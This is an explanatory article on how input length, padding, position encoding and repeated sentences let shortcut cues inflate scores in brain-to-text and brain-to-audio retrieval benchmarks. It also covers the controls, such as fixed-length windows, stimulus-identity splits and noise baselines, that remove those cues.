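# Shortcut cues in retrieval benchmarks: how input length and candidate sets raise scores, and how controls remove them

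## How a retrieval benchmark is scored, and how length alone can raise the score

Retrieval is the task of finding the item in a collection that matches a given input. A search engine retrieves web pages for a typed question, and a music-recognition app retrieves a song title for a few seconds of sound. Researchers compare retrieval methods using benchmarks, which are fixed tests with known answers. A benchmark gives a model an input, called the query, and a set of items, called the candidate pool. The model scores each candidate and ranks the candidates by score. Such benchmarks exist for text, images, video and speech. In brain research, the query may be a recording of brain activity from someone listening to a story, and the candidates may be snippets of the story's audio.

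A ranking shows where a model placed the right candidate but not why. Suppose a query lasts 2.4 seconds and the right candidate is the only one in the pool with the same duration. A model can then rank it first by comparing durations alone. How much this raises the score depends on the benchmark's scoring method.

### Ranks, recall and chance

Take a pool of $N$ candidates, exactly one of them correct for each query $q$ in a set $Q$, and write $r(q)$ for the place of the correct candidate in the ranking. Most benchmarks report recall at K (R@K), the share of queries whose correct candidate is among the K ranked highest. Many add the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second place, 1/3 for a third and so on:

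$$R@K = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[r(q) \le K], \qquad MRR = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \frac{1}{r(q)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the correct candidates for three queries rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, then R@1 is 33%, R@5 is 67% and MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

These scores are hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the expected score of a random ranking. A random ranking is equally likely to put the correct candidate in any of the $N$ places, so chance is $K/N$ for R@K and $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/N)/N$ for MRR. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches brain recordings to a pool of 1,464 audio segments, where chance is 0.068% for R@1, 0.683% for R@10 and about 0.54% for MRR. An R@10 of 10% would be nearly fifteen times chance in that pool, but equal to chance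 in a pool of 100.

Some tests ask for a class, such as a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the same class is correct for many queries. Frequent classes can dominate a plain average. If 60 of 100 queries have "the" as their answer and four other words have ten queries each, a model that always answers "the" scores 60%. Balanced accuracy instead computes accuracy for each class and then averages those values. The same model gets 100% on one class and 0% on the other four, so its balanced accuracy is 20%, the chance level for five classes.

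### What counts as a shortcut cue

Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 right when he could not.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard machine-learning definition of shortcuts, which are decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its smallest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes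 changed corners it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

In a benchmark, a shortcut cue is a feature that lets a system predict the right answer without the ability the designers want to measure. A length cue is a shortcut cue that comes from the duration, token count or number of parts of an input or candidate. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the task. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as the intended solution depends on the observer, and someone who wants to pair old tapes with their transcripts may be happy to use running time. Length becomes a problem when the score is supposed to be evidence of something else, such as speech content in a brain signal.

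Shortcut cues are easy to confuse with overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones, even from the same source. A shortcut still works on those new examples, so an ordinary held-out test set does not reveal it.

The other fault is leakage, where test material, or a near copy of it, also appears in the training data. Brain-recording datasets are prone to this because many people hear the same sentence, often more than once. A random split of the recordings then puts one person's response to a sentence in training and another person's response to it in the test. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a stimulus-identity split, which keeps all recordings for a stimulus in the same part. This split does not remove a length cue, because a new sentence still has a duration, and so does its matching candidate. Making all inputs equally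 long removes that cue but does not prevent leakage from repeated sentences. The two faults can also reinforce each other, because if a sentence occurs in both parts, the model can use its duration to identify an answer memorised in training.

### What length alone can achieve

We can calculate how much a length cue can raise the score before training a model. Suppose each of the $N$ candidates is the correct answer to exactly one query, and that query has the same length as its candidate. Let $n_b$ be the number of candidates with length $b$. A ranker that uses only length is a cue-only baseline, which is a model given only the suspected cue.

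For a query of length $b$, the ranker's best policy is to put the $n_b$ candidates of that length on top. It has no means of ordering them, so the correct one is equally likely to be in any of the first $n_b$ places. The chance that it falls within the first K is $\min(K, n_b)/n_b$. There are $n_b$ queries of this length, and together they contribute $n_b \times \min(K, n_b)/n_b = \min(K, n_b)$ expected successes. Adding up over all lengths and dividing by the number of queries gives

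$$R@K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b \min(K, n_b), \qquad R@1 = \frac{\text{number of distinct lengths}}{N}$$

The second formula follows because every length contributes exactly one success when K is 1. No ranker that uses only length can beat these values, because it cannot distinguish queries of the same length, and K places can hold at most $\min(K, n_b)$ of their answers.

A ranker that uses only item length can score well above chance. If eight candidates last 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.9, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 and 3.1 seconds, there are four distinct lengths, so R@1 is 4/8, or 50%, against a chance level of 12.5%. For R@2, the four lengths contribute 2, 2, 1 and 2 successes, which makes 7/8, or 87.5%, against 25% by chance. R@3 is 100%, and MRR is about 0.73, against 0.34 by chance.

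Since chance for R@1 is $1/N$, the length cue multiplies chance by the number of distinct lengths. How evenly the candidates are spread over those lengths affects R@2 but not R@1. Eight candidates grouped by length into five, one, one and one also give an R@1 of 50%, but their R@2 is only 62.5%.

The same ratio appears in computer security. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith examined how well an attacker can guess a secret in one try after seeing a program's output. If all secrets are equally likely and the output depends only on the secret, the probability of success is the number of possible outputs divided by the number of secrets. This is the R@1 formula, with candidates as the secrets and lengths as the outputs. Smith also expresses the result in bits. Picking one of eight candidates takes 3 bits, and four distinct lengths provide 2 of them, which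 leaves a 1/2 chance of picking correctly.

Smith argued mainly against measuring leaks by Shannon entropy, the usual average measure of information, because a secret can keep most of its entropy and still be easy to guess. The same objection applies to length cues. In the eight-candidate pool, the entropy of the lengths is about 1.55 bits with groups of five, one, one and one, and 2 bits with four groups of two, yet R@1 is 50% in both cases. Computing the score directly is therefore a better way to measure how much a cue can affect a leaderboard.

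A real model will usually combine length with whatever other information it can extract, which makes a high score hard to interpret. In the example, length alone identifies the correct item for the 2.4-second query and narrows the other queries from eight candidates to two or three. A content signal far too weak to pick one item out of eight may still distinguish between two. The model can then score higher than it would using length alone, even though most of its score still comes from length.

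### Coarse and imprecise lengths

Rounding merges lengths that were distinct, and every merger costs the length-only ranker one success at R@1. The eight candidates above give these scores as the rounding gets coarser:

| Lengths available to the ranker | Distinct lengths | R@1 | R@2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| To the tenth of a second | 4 | 50% | 87.5% |
| To the nearest second | 3 | 37.5% | 75% |
| To the nearest two seconds | 2 | 25% | 50% |
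| All equal | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |

The last row is at chance, so a test in which every input has the same length removes the length cue. Milder rounding may have no effect. Rounded to the nearest half second, the lengths become 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 seconds, and all four groups remain distinct.

Digital recording also rounds durations, but only slightly. The brain recordings that Zhang and colleagues use have 120 samples per second, so durations differ in steps of about 8 milliseconds. Sentences between one and four seconds long can therefore have about 360 different lengths. In a pool of a few hundred sentences, many could have a unique length.

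Exact lengths on both sides are the best case for the cue. Sometimes the ranker gets only an imprecise reading of the query's length, or has to infer a candidate's word count from a duration, which predicts it only roughly. Smith's general formula covers these cases too. With $m$ for a possible reading and $P(m \mid c)$ for the probability of that reading when candidate $c$ is the correct one,

$$R@1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \max_c P(m \mid c)$$

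For each reading, the best ranker picks the candidate that makes that reading most probable. If the reading in the eight-candidate pool is right 80% of the time and otherwise lands on a neighbouring length, each of the four readings contributes 0.8 to the sum instead of 1, and R@1 drops from 50% to 3.2/8, or 40%. If the readings had no connection with the candidates, the sum would be 1 and R@1 would be at chance, 1/8. R@1 falls gradually between these two extremes, so a rough length cue can still raise it well above chance.

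### How a neural network can extract length

A network can get an input's length from padding, even if the length is never supplied as a number. Networks process examples in batches, and every row in a batch must have the same number of steps, so programmers pad the shorter inputs, usually with zeros. At 120 samples per second, a 3.1-second recording has 372 steps and a 1.2-second recording has 144, so in the same batch the shorter one ends in 228 steps of padding. If the network averages over the whole row, the padding pulls that recording's average towards zero.

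To keep padding out of the calculation, programmers commonly add a mask, a second row with a 1 for every valid step and a 0 for every padded one. The sum of the mask is the length. Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, also need position numbers, because their central operation compares all steps at once and has no built-in order. Each step carries a code for its place in the sequence, so the code on the last valid step corresponds to the length. The padding, mask and position numbers stay the same when the recording is replaced with noise, which is how Zhang and colleagues could get an R@1 of 66.3% from pure noise in a test that ranks the next token of a sentence.

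Even when length information is available, training may not make use of it. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, tested whether it does with RoBERTa, a transformer for text. They trained the model to tell negative Amazon reviews from positive ones, keeping only negative reviews above 92 tokens and positive reviews below. The model scored 100% on test reviews with the same pattern and 0% on test reviews with the pattern reversed, although the wording still showed whether the customer was pleased. A model trained on the unfiltered reviews scored about 95% on both. On a task with three classes, the corresponding scores were 100% and 13.3%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

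These datasets were deliberately extreme, and according to the paper, most public ones do not have the problem. But the effect did not require perfect separation by length. When half of the length distributions overlapped, the Amazon model still scored 98% on examples that followed the pattern and 38% on those that went against it.

They also trained parts of the network separately. Training only the embedding layer, which holds the position codes, produced no length effect, whereas training only the encoder layers above it reproduced the full effect. This suggests that the effect is learned in the encoder layers, but the position codes may still contribute because the encoder layers receive them as input.

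Language models can even compute length by adding up the lengths of smaller pieces of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens, which are chunks of text of varying size, but no character counts. It adds up the token lengths internally and compares the running total with the line width. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studied the same task and found that deleting the three main directions of activity that carry this count, at a single layer, sharply increased line-breaking errors, so the count contributes to the prediction.

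Length can also affect a ranking in a benchmark that does not reward it. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compared the scores that text-retrieval models give to a single sentence of evidence with the scores they give to the same sentence followed by the rest of its document. The models scored the single sentence higher, although the evidence was identical. This bias in the model can push a relevant document below an irrelevant short one, whereas a length cue raises the benchmark score because length correlates with the correct answer.

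### Why weak brain signals favour the cue

Much of the evidence on length cues comes from electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG). EEG measures the electrical potentials that currents in the brain produce on the scalp, and MEG measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce outside the head. Both follow brain activity by the millisecond, but the signals are tiny. Bonavolontà, Vettoliere and colleagues (2025), in *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations*, put the fields at about 100 femtotesla, roughly a billionth of the Earth's magnetic field, and note that the skull and scalp distort the potentials in EEG. Tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons must act together to produce a measurable signal, according to *The brain timewise*. Researchers often have to average many responses to separate the signal from the noise, which isn't possible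 when a model must identify a sentence from a single hearing.

Under these conditions, a duration cue can have an advantage beyond its accuracy because networks can extract it easily. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data with one feature that indicated the label correctly 90% of the time and a second that was less reliable but much larger in the input. When the difference in size was big enough, networks relied more on the less reliable feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it. The study did not cover brain recordings, but the parallel is close because the brain's response to a particular word is hard to detect in the noise,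 while the start of the padding is easy to detect in every channel.

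## Sentence length in brain-to-text ranking

Brain-to-text research tries to recover the words a person hears or reads from recordings of brain activity. Many systems process one sentence at a time. If researchers cut each recording where the sentence begins and ends, its length matches the sentence's duration, and a model can use that duration regardless of what the signal contains. In May 2026, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters in the experiment in which pure noise produced an R@1 of 66.3%.

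### Whole sentences and three-second windows

The recordings come from the Gwilliams dataset, in which 27 English speakers listened to stories in an MEG scanner. They all heard the same audio, read by a computer voice, so each sentence lasted the same time for every listener.

Xinyu Zhang and colleagues cut the recordings at sentence boundaries, padded them to a common length and marked the valid steps with a mask. They trained a network to convert each recording into a sequence that Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI that normally takes sound, can take as input. The score comes from next-token ranking, in which the candidates are the tokens that could come next in the sentence.

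For comparison, they split each sentence into three-second windows so that all inputs had the same length. They scored both kinds of input with real MEG and with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve).

| Input | R@1, whole sentences | R@1, three-second windows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real MEG | 90.6% | 5.10% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.3% | 1.53% |
| Random ranking | 0.8% | 0.05% |

Gaussian noise contains no information about the story, yet with whole sentences it led to the right token two-thirds of the time. When the lengths were equal, nearly all of that success disappeared, as did most of the success with real MEG data.

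MEG scores 24 points above noise in the first column, but a weak signal raises the score more once length has narrowed the candidates, so this gap does not measure how much language the model reads from the brain. With three-second windows, the gap is 3.6 points.

### Why the two columns are hard to compare

Random ranking scores 0.8% with whole sentences and 0.05% with windows, a 16-fold difference. If each token were ranked against a fixed number of others, these scores would correspond to about 125 candidates for sentences and 2,000 for windows. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so part of the fall from 90.6% to 5.10% may come from a harder ranking task.

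Dividing each score by its own baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio has little room to rise with whole sentences. The baseline there is 0.8%, so even a perfect score would be only 125 times as high. Real MEG scores 113 times the random level with whole sentences and 102 times with windows, which makes the loss look small. Comparing MEG with noise within each column is safer, because both are ranked against the same candidates. Noise reaches 73% of the MEG score with whole sentences and 30% with windows, which still points to a large effect of length.

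Noise also scores well above random ranking when the length is fixed. Its score of 1.53% is close to the baseline in percentage points but about 30 times as high. Word frequency probably explains some of this. "The" is roughly one in twenty words in English text, so a model that ignores its input and always ranks common tokens first will easily beat a random order. Some length information may also have survived, since a seven-second sentence does not divide evenly into three-second windows and the paper does not explain how the remainder was handled.

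Next-token ranking also raises the question of whether the model received the true preceding words. Several papers criticise this practice, known as teacher forcing. One of them, *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), explains that it turns decoding into a series of separate word choices, because an early mistake can no longer spoil the rest of the sentence. A language model can also guess many words from the ones before them. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, measured the effect on a system that translates EEG from people reading into text. With teacher forcing, its BLEU-1 score, based on the share of output words that also occur in the true sentence, rose from about 14 to 39. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues do not specify which words their model received. In any case, the 90.6% is not comparable with their scores for audio retrieval, where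 a model matches a brain recording to a segment of sound.

Finally, the drop may have two causes. In their summary, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues attribute it to fixed windows together with stimulus-identity splits, which keep all recordings of a sentence in the same part of the data, but in their results section they mention only the fixed length. If they changed both, some of the drop occurred because the test no longer included sentences the model had memorised.

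### Training on noise or only testing on it

Xinyu Zhang and colleagues do not report whether they trained the next-token model on noise or trained it on MEG and used noise only in the test. For a separate check on audio retrieval, they report keeping the trained network and replacing only the test inputs.

The two procedures test different things. If a model trained on MEG still finds the right tokens when noise replaces the signal at test time, it must have learned to rely on something other than the signal. If the model was also trained on noise, its score shows how well a model can do when it has only length to learn from, and a model trained on real MEG might have learned something different. In both cases, 66.3% of the answers could be found without any brain data.

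Jo and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by running all four combinations of training and testing on EEG or noise. With the pretrained text model BART and no teacher forcing, BLEU-1 was between 13.7 and 14.2 in all four, so using EEG instead of noise made no useful difference in training or testing.

Testing a model on noise without also training one on noise can miss a length cue. In *NeuSpeech*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a Whisper-based model on MEG and obtained a BLEU-1 of 57.7, which fell to 0 when they gave the trained model Gaussian noise. This shows that the model responded differently to MEG and noise, but not that it was reading words. It may have learned to use duration together with general features of MEG signals that noise lacks. Training a second model on noise of the same lengths would have shown how high a model can score from duration alone.

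### Why familiar sentences help

NeuSpeech used the same Gwilliams recordings, as did *BrainECHO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024), whose Whisper set-up Xinyu Zhang and colleagues followed. Both papers report only 661 different sentences. Many people heard each sentence twice, which produced 29,174 recordings, or about 44 per sentence. If a random split puts 80% of the recordings in the training set, that set will contain about 35 recordings of a typical sentence.

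With so few sentences, duration identifies many of them. Suppose the durations of the 661 sentences were distributed uniformly at random over a range of five seconds. At 100 samples per second, the rate in BrainECHO, there would be 500 possible lengths, and the sentences would occupy about 367 of them. A ranker that uses only length could then identify the right sentence 367/661, or 56%, of the time. Real durations are less evenly spread, so this is only an illustration. A model that has identified a familiar sentence can supply all its tokens from memory, so a cue about the whole sentence can also raise a score for single tokens.

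Li and colleagues acknowledge that their padded inputs may help the model by carrying length information. Some of the model's errors fit this explanation. In a second dataset, where people listened to *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the model replaced "There were doors all around the hall" with "not much larger than a rat hole", another seven-word passage from the book. Li and colleagues link such errors to the difficulty of telling apart sentences of similar length. A system that recognised words one at a time would more often get a word or two wrong than swap one whole passage for another.

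Correct outputs can also look suspicious. Between parts of the Gwilliams stories, listeners heard lists of unrelated words in random order. The model perfectly reproduced one list, which began "holding fidgeting conveyed glanced". Knowledge of English doesn't make that sequence likely, so the model either decoded each word from the MEG or had memorized the list during training.

Results on unfamiliar material favour the second explanation. Li and colleagues quote a BLEU-1 of 6.91 for NeuSpeech on sentences absent from training. In *The Semantic Bottleneck*, Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) ran BrainECHO on recordings of one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories and tested it on sessions held out of training. They measured word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an output, divided by the number of words in the true text.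 The rate was 1.018 with MEG and 1.012 with noise, so the output needed more corrections than the true text had words. On the *Alice* recordings the rate had been 0.117, but the datasets differ in several ways, so the size of the change is hard to interpret.

These results show that the systems depend on familiar sentences, but the systems could be recognising those sentences by the brain's response rather than by their duration.

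### Looking up a sentence by its duration

Later in 2026, Chao Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the role of duration more directly in *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation*. They trained models to write out the phonemes, or speech sounds, of a sentence from its recording. The phoneme error rate is calculated like the word error rate, but over phonemes instead of words, so a rate of 0.25 means one correction for every four phonemes in the true text.

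The data were split in two ways. In the cross-subject split, the test set contained new listeners who had heard the same sentences as the listeners in training. For the Gwilliams recordings, the training set had 18 listeners, and the validation and test sets had two each. In the cross-sentence split, the test set contained sentences that were absent from training.

On new listeners, a model with absolute position numbers had an error rate of 0.244 with Gaussian noise and 0.362 with brain recordings. On new sentences, it did badly with both inputs.

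The model can't have recognised phonemes in noise, because noise contains none. The only information a noise input carries about the sentence is its length, and a sentence of a given length could contain almost any phonemes. To produce the right ones, the model must have learned which training sentence lasted that long. This works for a new listener, because the sentence has the same duration for everyone, but for a new sentence the model can at best retrieve a training sentence of the same length.

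If the model had instead learned how the brain responds to individual phonemes, noise should do badly on both splits and brain recordings should do better than noise on both, since new sentences consist of the same phonemes as old ones.

The failure on new sentences would be weak evidence by itself, because recordings from outside the head are so noisy that a model might fail there even if it used no shortcut. The case for a lookup rests on the combined result that a model given noise succeeds on familiar sentences but fails on unfamiliar ones.

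Noise may have done better than brain recordings on the cross-subject split because a model trained on noise can learn only from duration, whereas a model trained on brain recordings can also learn patterns peculiar to the people in its training data, which then lower its score on new listeners. Chao Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a leaderboard that used this split would rank the model trained on noise above the one trained on brain recordings.

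### Absolute, relative and no position numbers

The model can extract duration because of how it represents the order of its input. Chao Zhang and colleagues compared three versions:

- With absolute encoding, each frame carries a learned code for its place in the sequence. At 100 frames per second, the last valid frame of a 2.4-second sentence has the code for frame 240.
- With relative encoding, the model receives only the distance between two frames when it compares them. All distances above 50 frames count as 50, so no frame carries a number that depends on the total length.
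- With no encoding, the model receives neither kind of information.

Performance on new listeners rose substantially with absolute encoding. The team found the same pattern in two networks, one much simpler than the other, so the effect does not depend on one unusual design.

Relative encoding is the more informative control because it hides the absolute position of the last frame while preserving local order. If performance fell only when all position information was removed, the model could have done worse because it lost the order of the sounds. Relative encoding still blurs order over longer distances, so it does not fully rule out this explanation.

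All three versions used padding and masks. The mask excluded the padded steps from the network's comparisons between frames, which apparently left too little length information for the lookup to succeed. Whether a network benefits from the length information in a mask therefore depends on how it uses the mask.

Xinyu Zhang and colleagues attribute the 66.3% in the May experiment to padding and masks, but BrainECHO, whose set-up they followed, also adds learned position codes to the brain signal. If their model did the same, the position codes may have supplied much of the length information. They did not vary the encoding, so their experiment shows that length was the cue, but not how the model obtained it.

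### Counting the words in a sentence

Some systems decode words instead of whole sentences, but still process the words of a sentence together. They cut a window of brain activity around each word. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in a signal, turns each window into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A Transformer then receives all the embeddings from the sentence and predicts the words. A seven-word sentence produces seven embeddings, so the model can get the sentence's length from the number of embeddings, without using any brain activity.

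A sentence's word count makes some words more likely. Chao Zhang and colleagues give the example of one-word sentences, which are often replies such as "yes" or "okay". A model that receives a single embedding can rank such replies at the top. This can greatly affect balanced accuracy, because that metric gives a rare reply that occurs almost only in one-word sentences as much weight as "the".

To test the sentence-length cue, they compared natural sentences with sequences of 50 consecutive words, which all had the same number of embeddings. In both conditions, they also shifted the windows randomly by up to two seconds to weaken a separate cue from word duration. Balanced top-10 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right word is among the ten ranked highest, fell from 28.2% with natural sentences to 15.2% with 50-word sequences. Gaussian noise did about as well as brain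 recordings on natural sentences.

They do not state the vocabulary size for this comparison. Their tests use either 50 words, where chance is 20%, or 250 words, where chance is 4%. The figures almost certainly refer to 250 words, because 15.2% would be below chance with 50. The score therefore fell from about seven times chance to just under four times.

Unlike the duration lookup, the word count helps even on new test sentences, which the model could not have memorised. It helps because short sentences tend to contain the same kinds of words everywhere. A stimulus-identity split therefore does not remove this cue.

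The regrouping may also have removed cues other than word count. In a natural sentence, the first and last embeddings always belong to the first and last words, and English sentences begin and end with some words far more often than others. In a 50-word sequence, the sentence boundaries are unmarked. The 13-point drop therefore measures the value of knowing the sentence boundaries, which includes knowing the word count.

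Some of the remaining 15.2% could come from timing that survived the random shifts, so it can't be taken as a measure of what the model decodes from the brain either. Chao Zhang and colleagues report noise results for natural sentences but not for the sequences of 50, so there is no baseline to show how much timing could contribute.

### Length in the target

The target a model has to predict can also contain information about sentence length. Landau and colleagues trained a model to predict a sentence embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent the sentence's meaning, and then converted the prediction back into text. If the embeddings of long and short sentences lie in different regions, a model can get closer to the right one from the recording's duration alone.

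They measured this by correlating sentence length with the main directions of variation in three kinds of embedding. The correlation was 0.819 for SONAR, 0.569 for T5 and 0.432 for ADA. They chose ADA, although SONAR embeddings allowed more accurate reconstruction of the sentences. They also averaged the brain features over valid time steps only, so that padding would not affect the result.

Even ADA embeddings retain some length information. MEG had only a small advantage over noise: the system scored 0.830 with MEG and 0.819 with noise on BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are.

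## What fixed three-second brain recordings still reveal

Xinyu Zhang and colleagues used next-token ranking only to expose the length cue. In the main test of their May 2026 paper, which involves no text, a model receives three seconds of MEG and must find the three seconds of audio that the person was hearing then. All inputs and candidates are the same length, so the length cue behind the 66.3% noise score is absent.

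### Matching brain activity to sound

The test originated in *Decoding speech perception from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023), in which Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues trained a network to turn three seconds of brain activity into a description of the matching sound. They then ranked more than a thousand audio segments by how well each fitted that description.

On the Gwilliams recordings, a network trained to reproduce a spectrogram of the sound ranked the right segment first 3.0% of the time. Contrastive training, which teaches the network to score the right segment above wrong ones, raised this to 26.2%. Replacing the spectrogram with features from wav2vec 2.0, a speech model from Meta, raised it further to 41.3%.

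Xinyu Zhang and colleagues kept this design. Their network converts each MEG window $w$ into a grid $z_w$ of 1,024 features by 360 time steps, and wav2vec 2.0 provides a grid of the same size for each audio candidate $j$. The score is the sum of the products of matching cells:

$$L_{w,j} = \sum_{d,t} z_w(d,t)\,\tilde{y}_j(d,t)$$

Here $d$ runs over features, $t$ runs over time steps, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the audio grid scaled to a standard size so that a candidate with large values everywhere gets no advantage. The comparison is made moment by moment, which is essential. When Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026) averaged the features of a similar model over time in *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, retrieval dropped almost to chance.

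### Equal windows and new sentences

The first control is the fixed window length. If a word begins at time $t$, the MEG window runs from $t - 0.35$ to $t + 2.65$ seconds. This is the span from 0.5 seconds before the word's onset to 2.5 seconds after it, moved 150 milliseconds later because the brain takes time to respond to sound. Every window has 360 samples, so a ranker that uses only length performs at chance.

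Equal-length windows don't prevent the same sentence from appearing in both training and test data, so Xinyu Zhang and colleagues also split the data by stimulus identity. They identify each sentence by its audio file and its start and end points, and assign about 70% of the sentences to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing.

Holding out listeners instead would leave the repetition in place, because the new listeners heard the same stories. In *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of this repetition with UniCoRN, a system that generates text from brain recordings. The recordings came from people listening to stories during functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. When the researchers held out listeners, all the text in the test set also appeared in the training set.

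They then repeated the test with shuffled scans, which no longer matched the text, and with an additional test set that had no overlap with the training data. The scores are BLEU-1:

| Held out of training | Original test | Shuffled scans | Additional test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Listeners only | 49.6 | 47.4 | 18.4 |
| Stories only | 26.4 | 20.2 | 23.3 |
| Listeners and stories | 22.8 | 18.2 | 21.6 |

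With familiar stories, the system scored almost as well on the wrong scans as on the right ones, so it was mostly reproducing memorized text. Compared with the additional test, familiar text raised the score by 31 points and familiar listeners raised it by 3.

Yin and colleagues recommend holding out both sentences and listeners. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues hold out only the sentences, so all their listeners appear in both training and test. Their network also has a separate layer for each listener. Their results therefore apply to new speech heard by listeners in the training data, and performance on new listeners would need a separate test.

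UniCoRN includes a language model that can memorise whole passages. A retrieval network has no such component, so repeated speech may inflate its scores less. In one test, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues used familiar speech, holding out recording sessions instead of sentences. R@1 was 17.0%, compared with 44.4% for new sentences. But the pool had 7,011 candidates instead of 1,464, and the test recordings came from new sessions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

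### Overlapping windows and duplicate candidates

Even when the data is split by sentence, a training window that starts near the last word of a sentence continues for more than two seconds, often into the next sentence. If that next sentence is in the test set, the model trains on part of the test audio. To prevent this with the Gwilliams stories, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues deleted every training or validation window that overlapped a test window in time.

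As a last control, Xinyu Zhang and colleagues kept only one copy of each audio segment in the candidate pool. The Gwilliams test has 71,736 MEG windows but only 1,464 different audio segments, because each segment occurs in 49 recordings. A pool with one entry per MEG window would contain 49 identical copies of the right answer, and a model would have no basis for picking the one counted as correct.

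This also makes every candidate the right answer equally often, so a model that ignores its input and always favours the same candidates is right once in 1,464 times.

### What survives the controls

Xinyu Zhang and colleagues applied the test to three datasets. MOUS contains MEG from 96 people listening to Dutch, and Brennan contains EEG from 33 people listening to English. These are the results for their best network:

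| Dataset | Candidates | Chance R@1 | R@1 | R@10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gwilliams (MEG) | 1,464 | 0.068% | 44.4% | 73.6% |
| MOUS (MEG) | 825 | 0.12% | 21.7% | 46.6% |
| Brennan (EEG) | 388 | 0.26% | 0.72% | 7.2% |

MEG windows clearly contain information about the speech. The EEG result is above chance but too low to support much of a conclusion.

When Gaussian noise replaced the Gwilliams test windows, R@1 was 0.079%, or about 57 correct answers in 71,736 attempts. Random ranking would produce 49. Noise matched to the average and spread of each real window produced about 39. Retraining the network on noise could hardly have raised these scores, because the noise windows are all the same length and each candidate is correct equally often.

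It is harder to tell how much the controls changed the earlier scores. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues applied their controls to a version of the network from Défossez and colleagues. It scored 41.9% on Gwilliams, almost the same as the original 41.3%. It scored 16.1% on MOUS, compared with 36.8% originally, and 0.38% on Brennan, compared with 5.2%. These drops may have little to do with shortcuts, because the two papers use different pools and data splits, and Xinyu Zhang and colleagues used speech recognition to estimate the word timings for MOUS.

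### Brain activity, but not necessarily words

MEG sensors also pick up signals from the eyes and the heart. Semenkov and colleagues cite evidence that eye activity tracks the structure of speech and that heart activity varies with the intensity of a narrative. A network could use these signals to find the right audio, and the noise control would not reveal this, because it removes them along with the brain activity.

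Semenkov and colleagues therefore removed eye and heart signals from the Gwilliams recordings before training. Their network, about a twentieth the size of the one from Défossez and colleagues, still ranked the right segment first among 1,005 candidates 39.75% of the time. So a network can reach a score in this range without eye or heart signals, although those signals may have contributed to the other results.

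The same team examined which properties of the speech the network relied on. To test silence, for example, they replaced the MEG recorded during silent moments with MEG from the same person, taken either from other silent moments or from moments with sound. If the network uses the brain's response to silence, its performance should drop more when the replacement comes from moments with sound.

The right segment did rank lower with the wrong kind of filling than with the right kind, by 76 places on average. The difference was 61 places for loud sounds, 39 for vowels, 36 for abrupt changes in the sound, and only 7 for words that were hard to predict from their context.

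These numbers are not a strict ranking of importance. A pause usually takes up more of a window than a single word, so replacing it changes more of the input. Still, much of the score seems to come from the pattern of pauses and loudness. That pattern is real information from the brain and is good evidence for matching recordings to audio, but loudness may itself be a shortcut cue when testing whether a model can read words from the brain.

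### Most mistakes land in another sentence

The 1,464 Gwilliams candidates come from 123 sentences, about 12 from each, so about 99% of the wrong candidates belong to a different sentence from the right answer. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues found that 95.7% of the wrong first choices came from a different sentence, which is slightly less than random mistakes would produce.

In a second, more informative check, the team kept all the scores but ranked only the candidates from the right sentence, and R@1 rose from 44.1% to 87.9%. Some increase is inevitable with so few candidates left. Random ranking within the right sentence would give an R@1 of 8.4%, which is the number of sentences divided by the number of candidates (123/1,464). This is the first section's formula for a length cue, with sentences in place of lengths. The network does far better, so it is good at telling apart moments within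 a sentence, even though neighbouring windows share most of their audio.

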